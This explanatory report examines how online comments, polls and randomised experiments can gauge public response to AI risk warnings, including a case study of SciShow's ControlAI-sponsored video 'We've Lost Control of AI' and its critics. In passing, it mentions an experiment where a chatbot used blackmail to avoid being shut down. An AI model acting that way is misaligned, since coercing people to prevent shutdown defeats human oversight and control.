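# Online comments and measured public opinion as guides to AI risk messaging

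## What comments, polls and experiments can each show

Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups and online video makers have been trying to warn the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They publish open letters, buy adverts, hold marches and pay popular YouTubers to cover the subject. It is hard to tell whether any of this works. Online comments are the first evidence available, and they are free. Pollsters and academics also study public opinion about AI, using national surveys and randomised experiments, but their results come later and cover messages in general more often than a particular new one.

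The problem usually starts when a group publishes a warning about AI and, within a day, gets several hundred comments, most of them hostile. Commenters call the warning scaremongering, science fiction or marketing for the AI companies. The group then has to decide whether the message failed, and whether to drop it, reword it or pay to show it to more people.

Comments from friendly critics have the same problem. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched an advert about human extinction that it intended to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, rcc (2026) doubted that the advert would convince anyone new to the subject. It never defined superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or argued why it would threaten anybody. Another user replied that the advert seemed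 fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Both views are reasonable, but neither is based on responses from a cinema audience.

People who comment on a message, whatever their opinion, are a *vocal minority*, the small share of its audience that reacts in public. The rest are the *silent audience*. Commenters choose to speak up, and this *self-selection* means they may differ from people who stay silent. Self-selection can also make a message look better received than it is. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, told a room of video makers that he had practised saying "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* recounts that he found they wanted to hear more. But strangers who are happy to chat are self-selected too, and most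 people are polite to someone's face.

### Two kinds of warning, and who issues them

Warnings about AI are roughly of two kinds. An *extinction message* is a warning that advanced AI could escape human control or end humanity. A *present-harm message* is about damage people can see now or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

The best-known extinction message is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center, an American nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

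The sentence contains no argument. Its publishers had a fairly narrow purpose, which was to make the subject easier to raise and to let experts who took the risk seriously see how many others did. Judging the statement by whether it drew street protests holds it to a goal its publishers did not set. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to address the damage that AI is already doing.

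Campaigners often mix the two families. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 petition page fronted by online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers combined, warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. A few lines later, it also warns of scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves. A signature doesn't show which of these warnings persuaded the visitor.

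Four groups recur in the evidence on how such messages perform:

- ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. It pays creators to make videos, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page gives a count of more than 400 lawmakers briefed since November 2024.
- PauseAI is a volunteer protest movement. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it wants developers to stop work on the most advanced AI until they can prove it safe.
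- The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Its stated method, in the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, is to use media and data to raise awareness and encourage action.
- Social Change Lab is a British research organisation that studies protest movements, with the aim, as Commons Library's *Social Change Lab* describes it, of helping movements and their funders to be more effective.

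ControlAI and PauseAI campaign mainly on extinction, while the Seismic Foundation recommends talking about present harms. Some of the people who measure which message works best have already committed to an answer, or advise people who have. That is a good reason to look closely at how they got their results, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Four questions

"Did the message fail?" runs together several questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

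- What do the commenters think? Reading the comments is enough.
- What does the whole audience think? Somebody has to survey a random sample of that audience.
- Did the message change anyone's mind? Somebody has to run an experiment in which chance decides who sees the message.
- Did the message make anyone act? This takes the same kind of experiment, but the researchers have to record what people do as well as what they think.

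Comments are good evidence on the first question. They are an easy way to collect objections and misunderstandings that the makers of a message never thought of. If three people write that they took "superintelligence" to be a product name, then that confusion exists, and a rewrite may be worthwhile. The comments don't show how common the confusion is among everyone else.

View counts do not answer any of the four questions. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This is decent evidence that the new title got more people to click, though YouTube's recommendations may also have shifted for other reasons. The view count does not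 measure whether viewers came away more worried about AI or merely entertained.

### Random sampling

Suppose that 100,000 people watch a video warning about AI, and 70,000 of them find it convincing. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) If one in a hundred of the convinced viewers leaves a comment, and one in ten of the unconvinced viewers does, the video gets 700 friendly comments and 3,000 hostile ones. So 81% of the comments are hostile, even though 70% of viewers found the video convincing. Reading all 3,700 comments carefully would not correct this mismatch, nor would waiting for more if they arrived in the same proportions.

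Now suppose a researcher draws 1,000 names by lottery from the full list of viewers and gets an answer from every one. The result will be within about three percentage points of the true 70% roughly nineteen times out of twenty. In this method, called *random sampling*, chance decides who is asked, so a viewer's urge to speak doesn't affect who is counted. Kennedy (2017) writes in *How can a survey of 1,000 people tell you...*, a Pew Research Center explainer, that random sampling underlies all probability-based surveys. Yet most Americans told pollsters that even 1,500 to 2,000 respondents cannot represent the whole country, according to *Random and non-random samples*, a page of course readings. The same intuition probably makes a few thousand comments seem like stronger evidence than a poll of 1,000.

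Real polls fall short of the lottery. People whose names are drawn can refuse to answer, which lets some self-selection back in. Many pollsters skip the lottery and recruit from an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, then reweight the answers to match the population. It also matters which population a poll covers. *Foundations of Quantitative Research in Political Science*, a lesson from the American Political Science Association (APSA), makes defining the population the first step of any study. The adults of a country are a different population from the viewers of one video, and a video maker normally has no list of viewers to sample from. A national poll can therefore correct a wrong impression of what the public thinks about AI, but it doesn't show what a video's viewers thought of that video.

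Even with a perfect sample, a poll's results depend on what it asks. A person could truthfully answer "very concerned" to "How concerned are you about AI?" and "rent and hospitals" to "What are the most important problems facing the country?" The second question measures *salience*, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) defines as an issue's rank among the problems that the public considers important. The paper, by staff of the Seismic Foundation and partner organisations, argues that campaigners should try to raise salience because elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that few voters have in mind, whatever those voters would tell a pollster who asked. If that is right, a large majority can favour regulating AI while there is very little pressure to do it. A message that doesn't increase agreement, because most people already agreed,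 can still be useful if it moves AI up their list of important problems.

### Random assignment

A poll describes what people think at one moment. It cannot show that a message made them think it, because people who watch a message, like those who comment on it, choose to do so and may already have held that view.

A poll can make a video look very persuasive even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are worried about AI before a video comes out, and 200 of the worried and 100 of the unworried click on it. If the video has no effect, a perfectly accurate poll taken afterwards will still find that 67% of viewers are worried, compared with 43% of everyone else.

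Polling the same people before and after a campaign is better, but it still can't show what caused a change in their views. If worry about AI rises by five points in the month after the campaign starts, the cause could be the campaign or a round of layoffs. Asking viewers whether a video changed their minds has a different weakness, because to answer well they would have to know what they would think now if they had never seen it.

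The effect of a message on a person is the difference between what they think after seeing it and what they would have thought otherwise, and nobody can observe both. Researchers can estimate the average effect by letting chance decide who sees the message, a procedure called *random assignment*. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people from an opt-in panel and toss a coin for each, so that about 1,000 watch the warning and about 1,000 watch a gardening video of the same length. The two groups will start out similar in age, politics and even traits nobody thought to measure. If 60% of the first group and 54% of the second then say they support stricter rules on AI, the estimated *treatment effect* is six percentage points, give or take about four points for chance differences between the groups.

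Statistics teachers complain that students confuse random assignment with random sampling. Sampling determines who enters a study, and assignment then determines which condition each participant is put in. Random assignment works even if the participants don't resemble the wider population. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains that random assignment supports *internal validity*, which means the estimate reflects cause and effect within the sample. It does not settle *external validity*, which is whether the estimate carries over to the population.

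The invented experiment shows how much this can matter. Suppose three quarters of the 2,000 panel members are university graduates, and the warning moves graduates by 4 points and everyone else by 12. The average effect in the sample is then 6 points, as found, which is correct for those 2,000 people. In a country where two in five adults are graduates, the average would be nearly 9 points. If the warning had moved both groups equally, the unrepresentative sample would have made no difference. Even when the people missing from a sample hold different opinions, the experiment misestimates the average effect on the public only if they would have responded differently to the message.

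The distortion is often small. *Worth Weighting*, a study of survey experiments in political science, found that unweighted estimates did not differ much from estimates weighted to match the population. But those samples came from leading survey firms that try to make them representative, so the result is less reassuring for a test on whoever happened to be available. Researchers can also combine polls and experiments by randomly assigning different messages to respondents in a representative poll.

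*Random Assignment and Causal Inferences*, a statistics course text, warns that random assignment can still go wrong if people drop out. If an extinction video upsets some viewers so much that they close the window, those who remain are no longer comparable with the gardening group, and the video will look better than it is.

The design is worth checking when someone cites a *message test*, which is any study that compares how people respond to different wordings or themes. Some message tests use random assignment and measure opinions afterwards. Others show participants several messages and ask them to pick the most compelling one, which ranks the messages by appeal. People may well be good judges of what moves them, but this second design can't test that assumption because it has no comparison group.

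### From opinion to action

Campaigners mostly want people to act, for example by writing to a representative, signing a petition, donating or attending an event. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab's director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who tell pollsters that AI concerns them and the few who take part in any campaign. The proposed experiment would record both what people intend to do and tangible actions such as signing a petition.

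Stated willingness to act is easy to confuse with action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised test on 3,467 British adults, and the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes its outcome measure as "willingness to act". Willingness is closer to action than a general opinion is, but it is still a survey answer, and ticking "likely" next to "contact my MP" takes much less effort than writing the letter.

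Counting real actions has the opposite weakness. ControlAI credits its support among British lawmakers partly to the thousands of messages that members of the public have sent them. But some of those people might have written anyway, and a total with no comparison group doesn't show how many wrote because of a particular video or advert. To find out, an organisation would have to withhold the video or advert from some people at random and count the letters from both groups. This is more expensive than a survey and much more expensive than reading comments. Without such a test, an organisation may end up with messages that work in a controlled setting but don't get anyone to act outside it, a risk that the proposal on Manifund lists among the project's own possible failures.

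## Who comments online and how they differ from the audience

Before a comment reaches the maker of a message, a platform has to show someone the message, and that person has to pay attention, feel strongly enough to write, and get past the moderators. The platform then decides how prominently to display the comment, and existing comments affect who writes next. Each step can change the mix of opinions, so the minority who comment can end up quite unlike the rest of the audience without anybody intending it.

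### From viewers to commenters

Many people see warnings about AI without looking for them. On Facebook, over 80% of political content comes from sources that are not explicitly political, mainly news pages and non-political pages, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). A video about AI on a popular science channel probably reaches people in a similar way. Some viewers care about AI and others just like the channel, and their comments don't show which group they belong to.

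Very few people who see a post reply to it. In *Unveiling the drivers of active participation in social media discourse*, Baqir, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined more than 17 million tweets from the debate over military aid to Ukraine. They divided each tweet's replies by the number of times it had appeared on a screen. The average was 0.24%, or about one reply per 400 appearances. The average for likes, which take less effort, was 1.1%. Appearances are an imperfect count of readers, because one person can scroll past the same tweet several times without reading it.

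Reaction rates also tended to be lower for accounts with more followers (correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.57, depending on the kind of reaction). A large channel will therefore probably get fewer comments per view than a small one, so a low rate is weak evidence that a video bored people. A high rate isn't a sign of quality either, since links to unreliable news sources were associated with more reactions.

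### How few people write most of the posts

Those who do write differ greatly in how much they write, which researchers call *participation inequality*. Pew Research Center (2019) matched survey answers to Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10% of American users wrote 80% of all tweets by Americans. In a later Pew study, reported by Social Media Today, the most active 25% wrote about 97%. On TikTok, Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active 25% of American adult users made 98% of the public videos posted by that population, and about half of adult users there had never posted one. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online.

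Making a video takes much more work than commenting on one, so these figures may overstate the problem for comment sections. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) has the most direct evidence. Its dataset contains 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active 50% wrote 15%.

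To see who caused the imbalance, Kim and Noh calculated how far each user's comment count *N* differed from the average μ, as (*N* − μ)/μ. The top 1% scored between 23 and 30, meaning they wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter. The data exclude readers who never commented, so the inequality among all readers must be even greater.

Heavy commenters were also ruder. Kim and Noh trained a language model to classify comments as civil, uncivil or hateful, then ran it on a random 1% of comments from each group. It rated 61% of comments from the least active 40% of users as civil and 6% as hateful. For the most active 1% of users, those shares were 40% and 15%. The classifier probably misses coded insults, but four other models also found more hateful comments among the more active users.

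Hostility that recurs across videos warning about AI may come from the same people, since heavy commenters probably comment on many of them. Counting distinct accounts is an easy way to check. Comments were most concentrated among heavy commenters under political stories and less so under technology stories, and in every category the concentration rose with a story's popularity. A warning that spreads widely or becomes a partisan fight may therefore get comments less typical of its audience than one that stays among technology readers. Hostility in Kim and Noh's data refers to tone, so a person who swears at AI companies may still fully agree with the warning.

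Participation inequality makes comments misleading only if heavy posters' views differ from everyone else's. Pew's 2019 study provides some evidence that their views can be similar. On many attitudes, frequent tweeters differed only modestly from people who rarely tweeted, though they were much more likely to be women and to tweet about politics.

That comparison also has a self-selection problem, because it covers only people who agreed to share their account names. *Combining Survey and Social Media Data* reports that in a 2020 survey of 2,560 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, those willing to share their accounts held more positive opinions of COVID-19 measures than the rest. The size of the distortion probably varies by topic, depending on how closely people's opinions correlate with their urge to write.

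### Strong opinions

People with strong opinions usually feel a greater urge to comment. The clearest evidence of this *extremity bias* comes from product reviews, where most ratings are very high, some are very low and few fall in between. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Stahl, 2019) covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. The pattern occurred on different platforms, but its strength varied with how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

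The extreme ratings common on Amazon seem to reflect who chooses to write reviews more than how divisive the products are. Researchers had everyone in a group review the same music CD, including people who would never have bothered otherwise. Most ratings fell in the middle, with 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon, the same CD had the usual large cluster of top ratings, a smaller cluster of bottom ones, and a higher average.

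Reviews lean positive partly because people buy things they expect to like. Early buyers may also have different tastes from later ones. *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* models this possibility and warns that readers may not correct for the difference. A video's first viewers are often the channel's subscribers. When they are, the first comments may be too friendly, and a later wave of hostile comments may reflect new viewers more than earlier viewers changing their minds.

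Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* reports a survey in which only 9% of users said they often posted about political or social issues. In both parties, users with relatively moderate views were more reluctant than other users to post about these issues.

### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their opinion is unpopular avoid voicing it. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it from speaking. She called this the *spiral of silence*. If it operates in the comments on videos about AI risk, a few early comments dismissing the warning as hype could silence worried viewers even when they are the majority.

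Commenters are hard to compare with the rest of the audience because people who don't comment leave no trace. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, avoided this problem by recruiting people first and then observing who commented. They admitted 520 American Reddit users to six private discussion groups, where researchers posted 20 political issues over four weeks. They sent weekly surveys to everyone, including those who wrote nothing. In total, 331 people posted 5,819 comments, and the most active commenter wrote 114.

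People who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were less likely to write anything. But among people who had written at least once, those who found the discussions toxic wrote more. A nasty atmosphere seems to discourage most people from commenting and encourage a few, and an outsider sees only what those few write.

The spiral of silence theory had less support. It predicts that people who see their own views as further from the group's will write less, but among those who commented, they wrote more. This evidence against the theory isn't decisive. The participants were mostly liberal and mostly agreed with each other, so there were few real dissenters, and people who had already commented are the least likely to be afraid to speak up. Kim and Noh also cite work by Masullo, Lu and Fadnis suggesting that anger makes people speak up whatever the prevailing opinion.

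Some users in Pew's survey gave fear of attack as a major reason for rarely posting about politics. So there is fairly good evidence that people stay quiet when they expect abuse, but much weaker evidence that they do so merely because they are outnumbered.

### Moderation, ranking and copying

Outsiders can't see the comments that moderators delete. If a channel removes abuse, and most of the abuse comes from people who reject the message, the remaining comments will make approval look higher than it is. An organisation that wants to learn from its comments could save a copy before moderators delete any.

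Gentler forms of moderation, such as reminders to stay civil, may change very little. Oswald and colleagues reminded two of their six groups to stay civil and paid members of two others $2 for each day they commented. The payments spread participation somewhat more evenly, while the reminders had no detectable effect. The test was weak because each condition had only two groups and the discussions were already civil, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't try removing or penalising toxic comments, which might work better.

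Platforms then give more prominence to the surviving comments and posts that get reactions. This is a central concern of *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Oswald and four colleagues. Iyer (2025), summarising it in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, writes that engaging content may not represent most users' views. The preprint recommends showing people how many others viewed a post as well as how many shared it. A campaigner can similarly read a random selection of comments instead of the top ones, although this removes the effect of ranking but not of self-selection.

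Early reactions may also affect how much people comment later. In the Reddit experiment, people whose comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more on later days. Upvotes may have encouraged them, or people who write popular comments may have more to say. The researchers didn't assign votes at random, so they can't separate these explanations.

A well-connected minority may not always be able to make itself look like a majority. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* reports computer simulations that placed stubborn holders of a minority opinion at points in a network with different numbers of connections. Their position only marginally changed how common other users thought the opinion was. Simulated users are not people, but the result is a reason to put less weight on connections, and more on volume of posting, when explaining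 why a minority opinion seems more common than it is.

### What readers conclude from comments

People who produce a message also read its comments, and they are prone to the same mistakes as other readers. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argued in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024) that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, which gives people a false idea of what others think. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users* includes the abstract of their review.

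*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 American adults. On average, participants guessed that about 43% of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, but the measured figure was 3.1%. Participants had read the definition of "toxic", and in the second study they were good at identifying sample comments that met it.

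The size of the gap depends heavily on how severe toxicity is defined. A comment counted as severely toxic if software estimated that nine in ten people would see it that way, and by that definition people's guesses were thirteen times too high. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five in ten, the true figure rose to 33%, and people overestimated it by about eight percentage points.

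In the first study, the 3.1% of accounts that had posted something toxic wrote 33% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not. Participants put that group's share of content at 38%, which is nearly right, but they thought the group made up 38% of users. A campaigner who has just read several hundred hostile comments could easily make the same error and overestimate how many people wrote them.

Readers can also overestimate how outraged a writer is. The psychologist William Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, then asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group.

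Correcting people's impressions of commenters seems to help. In their third study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 611 people either to learn the true figures about commenters or to read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the figures felt better, saw less moral decline in the country and had a more accurate idea of what content other Americans wanted. Their general cynicism and trust in human nature didn't change. The experiment tested the effect of learning facts about commenters, not of reading comments, so it shows only that people can correct a wrong impression they already have.

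### Organised campaigns and machine-written comments

Organisations also recruit people to comment, and a British consultation on AI and copyright shows how much difference this can make. From December 2024 to February 2025, the government asked whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on copyrighted work. It preferred to let them use such work unless the owner opted out.

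The consultation drew 11,520 responses, a count that Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, gives. More than 3,000 of them used template letters or template survey answers that interested organisations had written and distributed, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Among people who used the online survey, the results were:

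| Option | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The 88% figure describes the people who responded, not the British public. The government attributed the result partly to the large response from individual creators and the creative industries, and most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two options that allowed training. The replies were still genuine. Someone who sends a template letter usually agrees with it, and getting thousands of people to send one shows that a group is organised.

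Although the responses were unrepresentative, they helped to change national policy. In March 2026 the government gave up its preferred option "in light of the strong views from the consultation", as well as gaps in the evidence and changes in AI and in other countries. The Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026) quotes the passage.

Machine-written comments are harder to deal with than template letters, which are easy to spot because they share wording. Kim and Noh looked for bots among the top 1% of Naver commenters by counting how many single-character edits would turn one comment into another, and found that few accounts posted near-copies. That check suited comments written up to 2020, but a language model can now phrase the same complaint in many ways. About 80 British officials read the copyright responses without using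 AI, and even careful readers may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a well-phrased reply. If they can, it's still not obvious that they should discard the machine-written ones, since many people use AI to help them express views they really hold.

### Why comments are still worth reading

Comments were also useful in the copyright consultation because respondents proposed options that the government had not listed, such as exceptions limited to activities like research. A survey with four boxes to tick would have missed them. Viewers of an AI warning can likewise raise new objections, and they can catch factual errors, such as a wrong date on a chart. One accurate correction is enough to fix an error, even if the person who sends it is not typical of the audience.

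But such corrections are rare. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of false news, examined 294,988 people who commented on Facebook posts. Only 7.1% ever challenged what they were reading, and most of those did so only once. A lack of complaints about an error is therefore poor evidence that viewers didn't notice it.

Online reactions also sometimes agree with polls. *Public Response to Obamacare on Twitter* found that tweets about the American health law gave results comparable to conventional polling. *Public opinion to the introduction of minimum unit pricing in Scotland* makes a similar claim about a minimum price for alcohol, though its numbers are less convincing. About 35% of tweets were positive and 28% negative, while two earlier surveys had found 47% support against 44% opposition, and 52% against 25%. The tweets and surveys both showed more support than opposition,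 but they would agree on that half the time by chance. A bigger problem is that nobody could have known the tweets were accurate without the polls.

Commenters may also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Courthouse News reported a Pew analysis in which 6% of Twitter users wrote 73% of tweets about national politics. Journalists and politicians see those tweets, but they don't learn what the silent audience thinks unless someone runs a poll. A campaign that needs a few thousand people to write to their representatives may care more about people who speak up than about the average viewer. But those who leave angry comments and those who write to lawmakers may not be the same people, and a campaign would have to track both groups to find out.

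## The video "We've Lost Control of AI" and the reaction to it

ControlAI paid for "We've Lost Control of AI", an episode of SciShow, an educational YouTube channel with more than 8 million subscribers. Hank Green, a science communicator who has made YouTube videos for nearly 20 years, hosted it. ControlAI (2025) announced the video on the social network Bluesky on 31 October 2025. The video drew public criticism and asked viewers to take political action, so it could be used to compare people who complained about a message with people who acted on it, but most of the figures needed are private.

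### What the video argued and who paid for it

Green opened with a warning of catastrophe. According to the rough transcript in fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, an early draft of a critical essay, he told viewers that computer code can now mimic a person's agency without anyone really knowing how, and likened it to a black box. The video also compared AI's development with the Manhattan Project. Its other evidence included an AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an Anthropic test involving bioweapons, and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive about how little people understand AI's inner workings.

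Green also cited the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk. He read nearly the whole sentence aloud but left out the word "extinction", as fromjason.xyz's finished essay, *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), points out. The video's description left it out too, although the linked ControlAI page used the word three times. The video was therefore milder than its funder's usual message, and hostile reactions to it don't clearly show how people respond to extinction messages.

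At the end, Green recommended ControlAI to viewers who wanted to help. The video's description linked to a ControlAI page with SciShow's name in the address, according to a copy in *Silicon Valley Is Losing Control*, a page of scraped video listings. The ControlAI page offered tools for contacting politicians. Using a separate address for each video lets a campaign count how many visitors come from each one.

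ControlAI's funding of the video was known. The group said publicly that it had "partnered" with SciShow, and critics named it as the sponsor. The description of SciShow's earlier video *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* also called that episode a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that warns about AI. But "partnership" is vague, and some viewers could take it to mean that an organisation had supplied expertise. fromjason.xyz complained instead that the whole video was an advert, whereas an ordinary sponsor puts an advert in the middle of a video the channel wanted to make anyway.

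Even people who like such videos can object to this arrangement. One commenter on *RA x ControlAI video*, a LessWrong post about ControlAI's partnership with the animation channel Rational Animations, called the video great but wished it had not ended by asking people to support a single organisation. The commenter thought a general overview of what people can do would age better and be less likely to betray viewers' trust.

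### The critics' objections

Two critics set out their objections at length. The blogger at fromjason.xyz published an essay on 3 December 2025. Carl Brown, who has worked in software since the 1980s and runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, made a rebuttal called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* and then a broader one, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, which also criticised the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill.

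One objection was that the video relied on a few linked organisations. The draft essay overstated this by tracing every source to Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety. The olympiad result came from OpenAI, and many signatories of the Statement on AI Risk work at universities. But there are real links. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. A science channel would normally look for sources with less of a stake in the subject.

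Both critics also thought that extinction talk serves the AI industry. They argued that if lawmakers believe AI could end humanity, they will require licences that only the biggest companies can get, which will eliminate free, openly available models. Brown said that ControlAI had proposed a collaboration, and that research into the group made it feel like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". Licensing could well favour large companies, but ControlAI seems less likely to be working on their behalf, because it campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which several of them are trying to build. A version of the critics' suspicion also exists inside the industry. Political fundraising groups backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse the AI safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, as well as of holding back American progress.

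The critics' third complaint was that the video neglected present harms. They thought Green should have cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement that lists disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Brown's source list names several Nobel laureates who signed only that document, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. The critics' suggestion is reasonable, and including those harms might have lost the video fewer sceptical viewers. But the Red Lines text also warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", so it supports part of what the video argued. Researchers have run experiments to test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms.

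fromjason.xyz got some facts about the two documents wrong. The essay calls the Red Lines text the original and says that the Statement on AI Risk was not the one with multiple Nobel laureates. In fact the Statement on AI Risk came out two years before the Red Lines, and two of its signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, won Nobel Prizes in 2024.

Brown's factual objections to the video are a mixed bag:

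- Brown called the Manhattan Project comparison false. The project began in June 1942 and produced usable bombs by August 1945, while work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, goes back to the 1940s. This depends heavily on when one starts the clock. AI looks slow if it starts with the first neural networks and fast if it starts with the design behind modern chatbots, which dates from 2017.
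- The mathematics olympiad had rebuked OpenAI over the claims it made about its result. But Google DeepMind's system reached the same gold-medal score that year, and the olympiad's own coordinators graded it, so AI really had reached that level.
- Anthropic had switched off its model's safeguards for the bioweapons test. Testers do this to find out what a model is capable of. Viewers who don't know about it could easily think that the public version behaves the same way, so this is probably Brown's best point.

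Not all forum users who discussed Brown's first rebuttal agreed with it. One found the accusation of lying disingenuous, and others argued about whether anyone understands how large models produce their answers. None of these essays, videos or threads shows how many viewers shared the objections.

### Green's reply

Brown's second source list includes the video *Responding to (mostly) Thoughtful AI Comments*, apparently Green's answer to viewers. Judging by the title, Green picked comments that seemed worth answering. That's sensible, but it adds a second layer of selection, so the video is an even poorer guide to the whole audience than the full set of comments.

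In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer published a statement in which Green defended covering the subject. He said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Green said he leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he was a very optimistic person. Viewers who thought he was predicting extinction had therefore misread him, or at least overestimated his certainty.

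### What the figures show about everyone else

The best available number is the episode's view count, which The Philadelphia Inquirer put at 1.8 million by April 2026. Another paid collaboration had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 in total. Paying creators clearly got ControlAI a far larger audience than it could reach alone, but view counts don't measure what those viewers thought.

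Likes would add a little evidence of how viewers reacted. YouTube shows them publicly, but since 2021 it has shown dislikes only to the channel that posted the video. In an early snapshot, SciShow's Future of Life Institute episode had 194,847 views and what appear to be 10,193 likes, or about 5%. Even if the ControlAI episode got likes at the same rate, about 19 in 20 views would have come without a like, and the public count would not show how many of those viewers disapproved.

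The figures on how many people took action come from ControlAI itself. ControlAI (2026) reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 it published 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. That total counts people once for each channel they subscribe to, and many subscribers never see a particular video. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used ControlAI's tools to send lawmakers more than 160,000 messages, or about five each, so the message count overstates how many people responded. ControlAI later gave a total of more than 195,000 messages.

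ControlAI has not said how many of these people came from SciShow. If all 30,000 had, about 1.7% of the video's views would have led to a message through ControlAI's website. The true share must be lower, because there were 13 other videos and people also found the tools in other ways. This share is a poor measure of whether the video persuaded people, because even worried people rarely take part in campaigns. It also leaves out viewers who wrote without using the tools and those who live in other countries.

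The few details available on individual videos suggest that the response depends a lot on what a video asks viewers to do. According to someone who had spoken to ControlAI's staff, a video by the much smaller channel Siliconversations produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, more than the group's partnership with Rational Animations did. The Siliconversations video was entirely about sending emails. This is a second-hand report about two videos from channels with different audiences, so it's only weak evidence that a more insistent request works better. Still, it's a reason not to treat a low number of emails as proof that viewers rejected the argument.

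Other totals rose at around the same time, but the video's contribution to them is unclear. By 10 November 2025, ten days after announcing the video, ControlAI was celebrating more than 100,000 signatures on a joint statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Some signatories may have watched SciShow, but the statement had many other promoters, and nobody has published a count of signatures by source.

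SciShow and ControlAI could settle some of this by publishing what they have. YouTube gives a channel's owner private data on:

- when viewers stopped watching;
- how many were already subscribers;
- how many pressed dislike;
- how many subscribed or unsubscribed because of the video.

ControlAI should be able to count visits to its SciShow page and the messages that followed, and use those counts to work out what share of viewers clicked, wrote or left early. The counts wouldn't show whether the video changed anyone's mind. Nobody appears to have published a survey of the video's viewers, so there is no good estimate of how many agreed with Green, with Brown or with neither.

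### The ChatGPT backlash of 2026

Green faced a second controversy in the summer of 2026, this time over his own use of AI. It began when he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use, in a video that Axios' *The AI perception bubble* dates to 29 July. Some viewers concluded that he was reading an AI-written script. Green replied that the line was his own, an unplanned response to a guest, but he admitted to using ChatGPT heavily for research.

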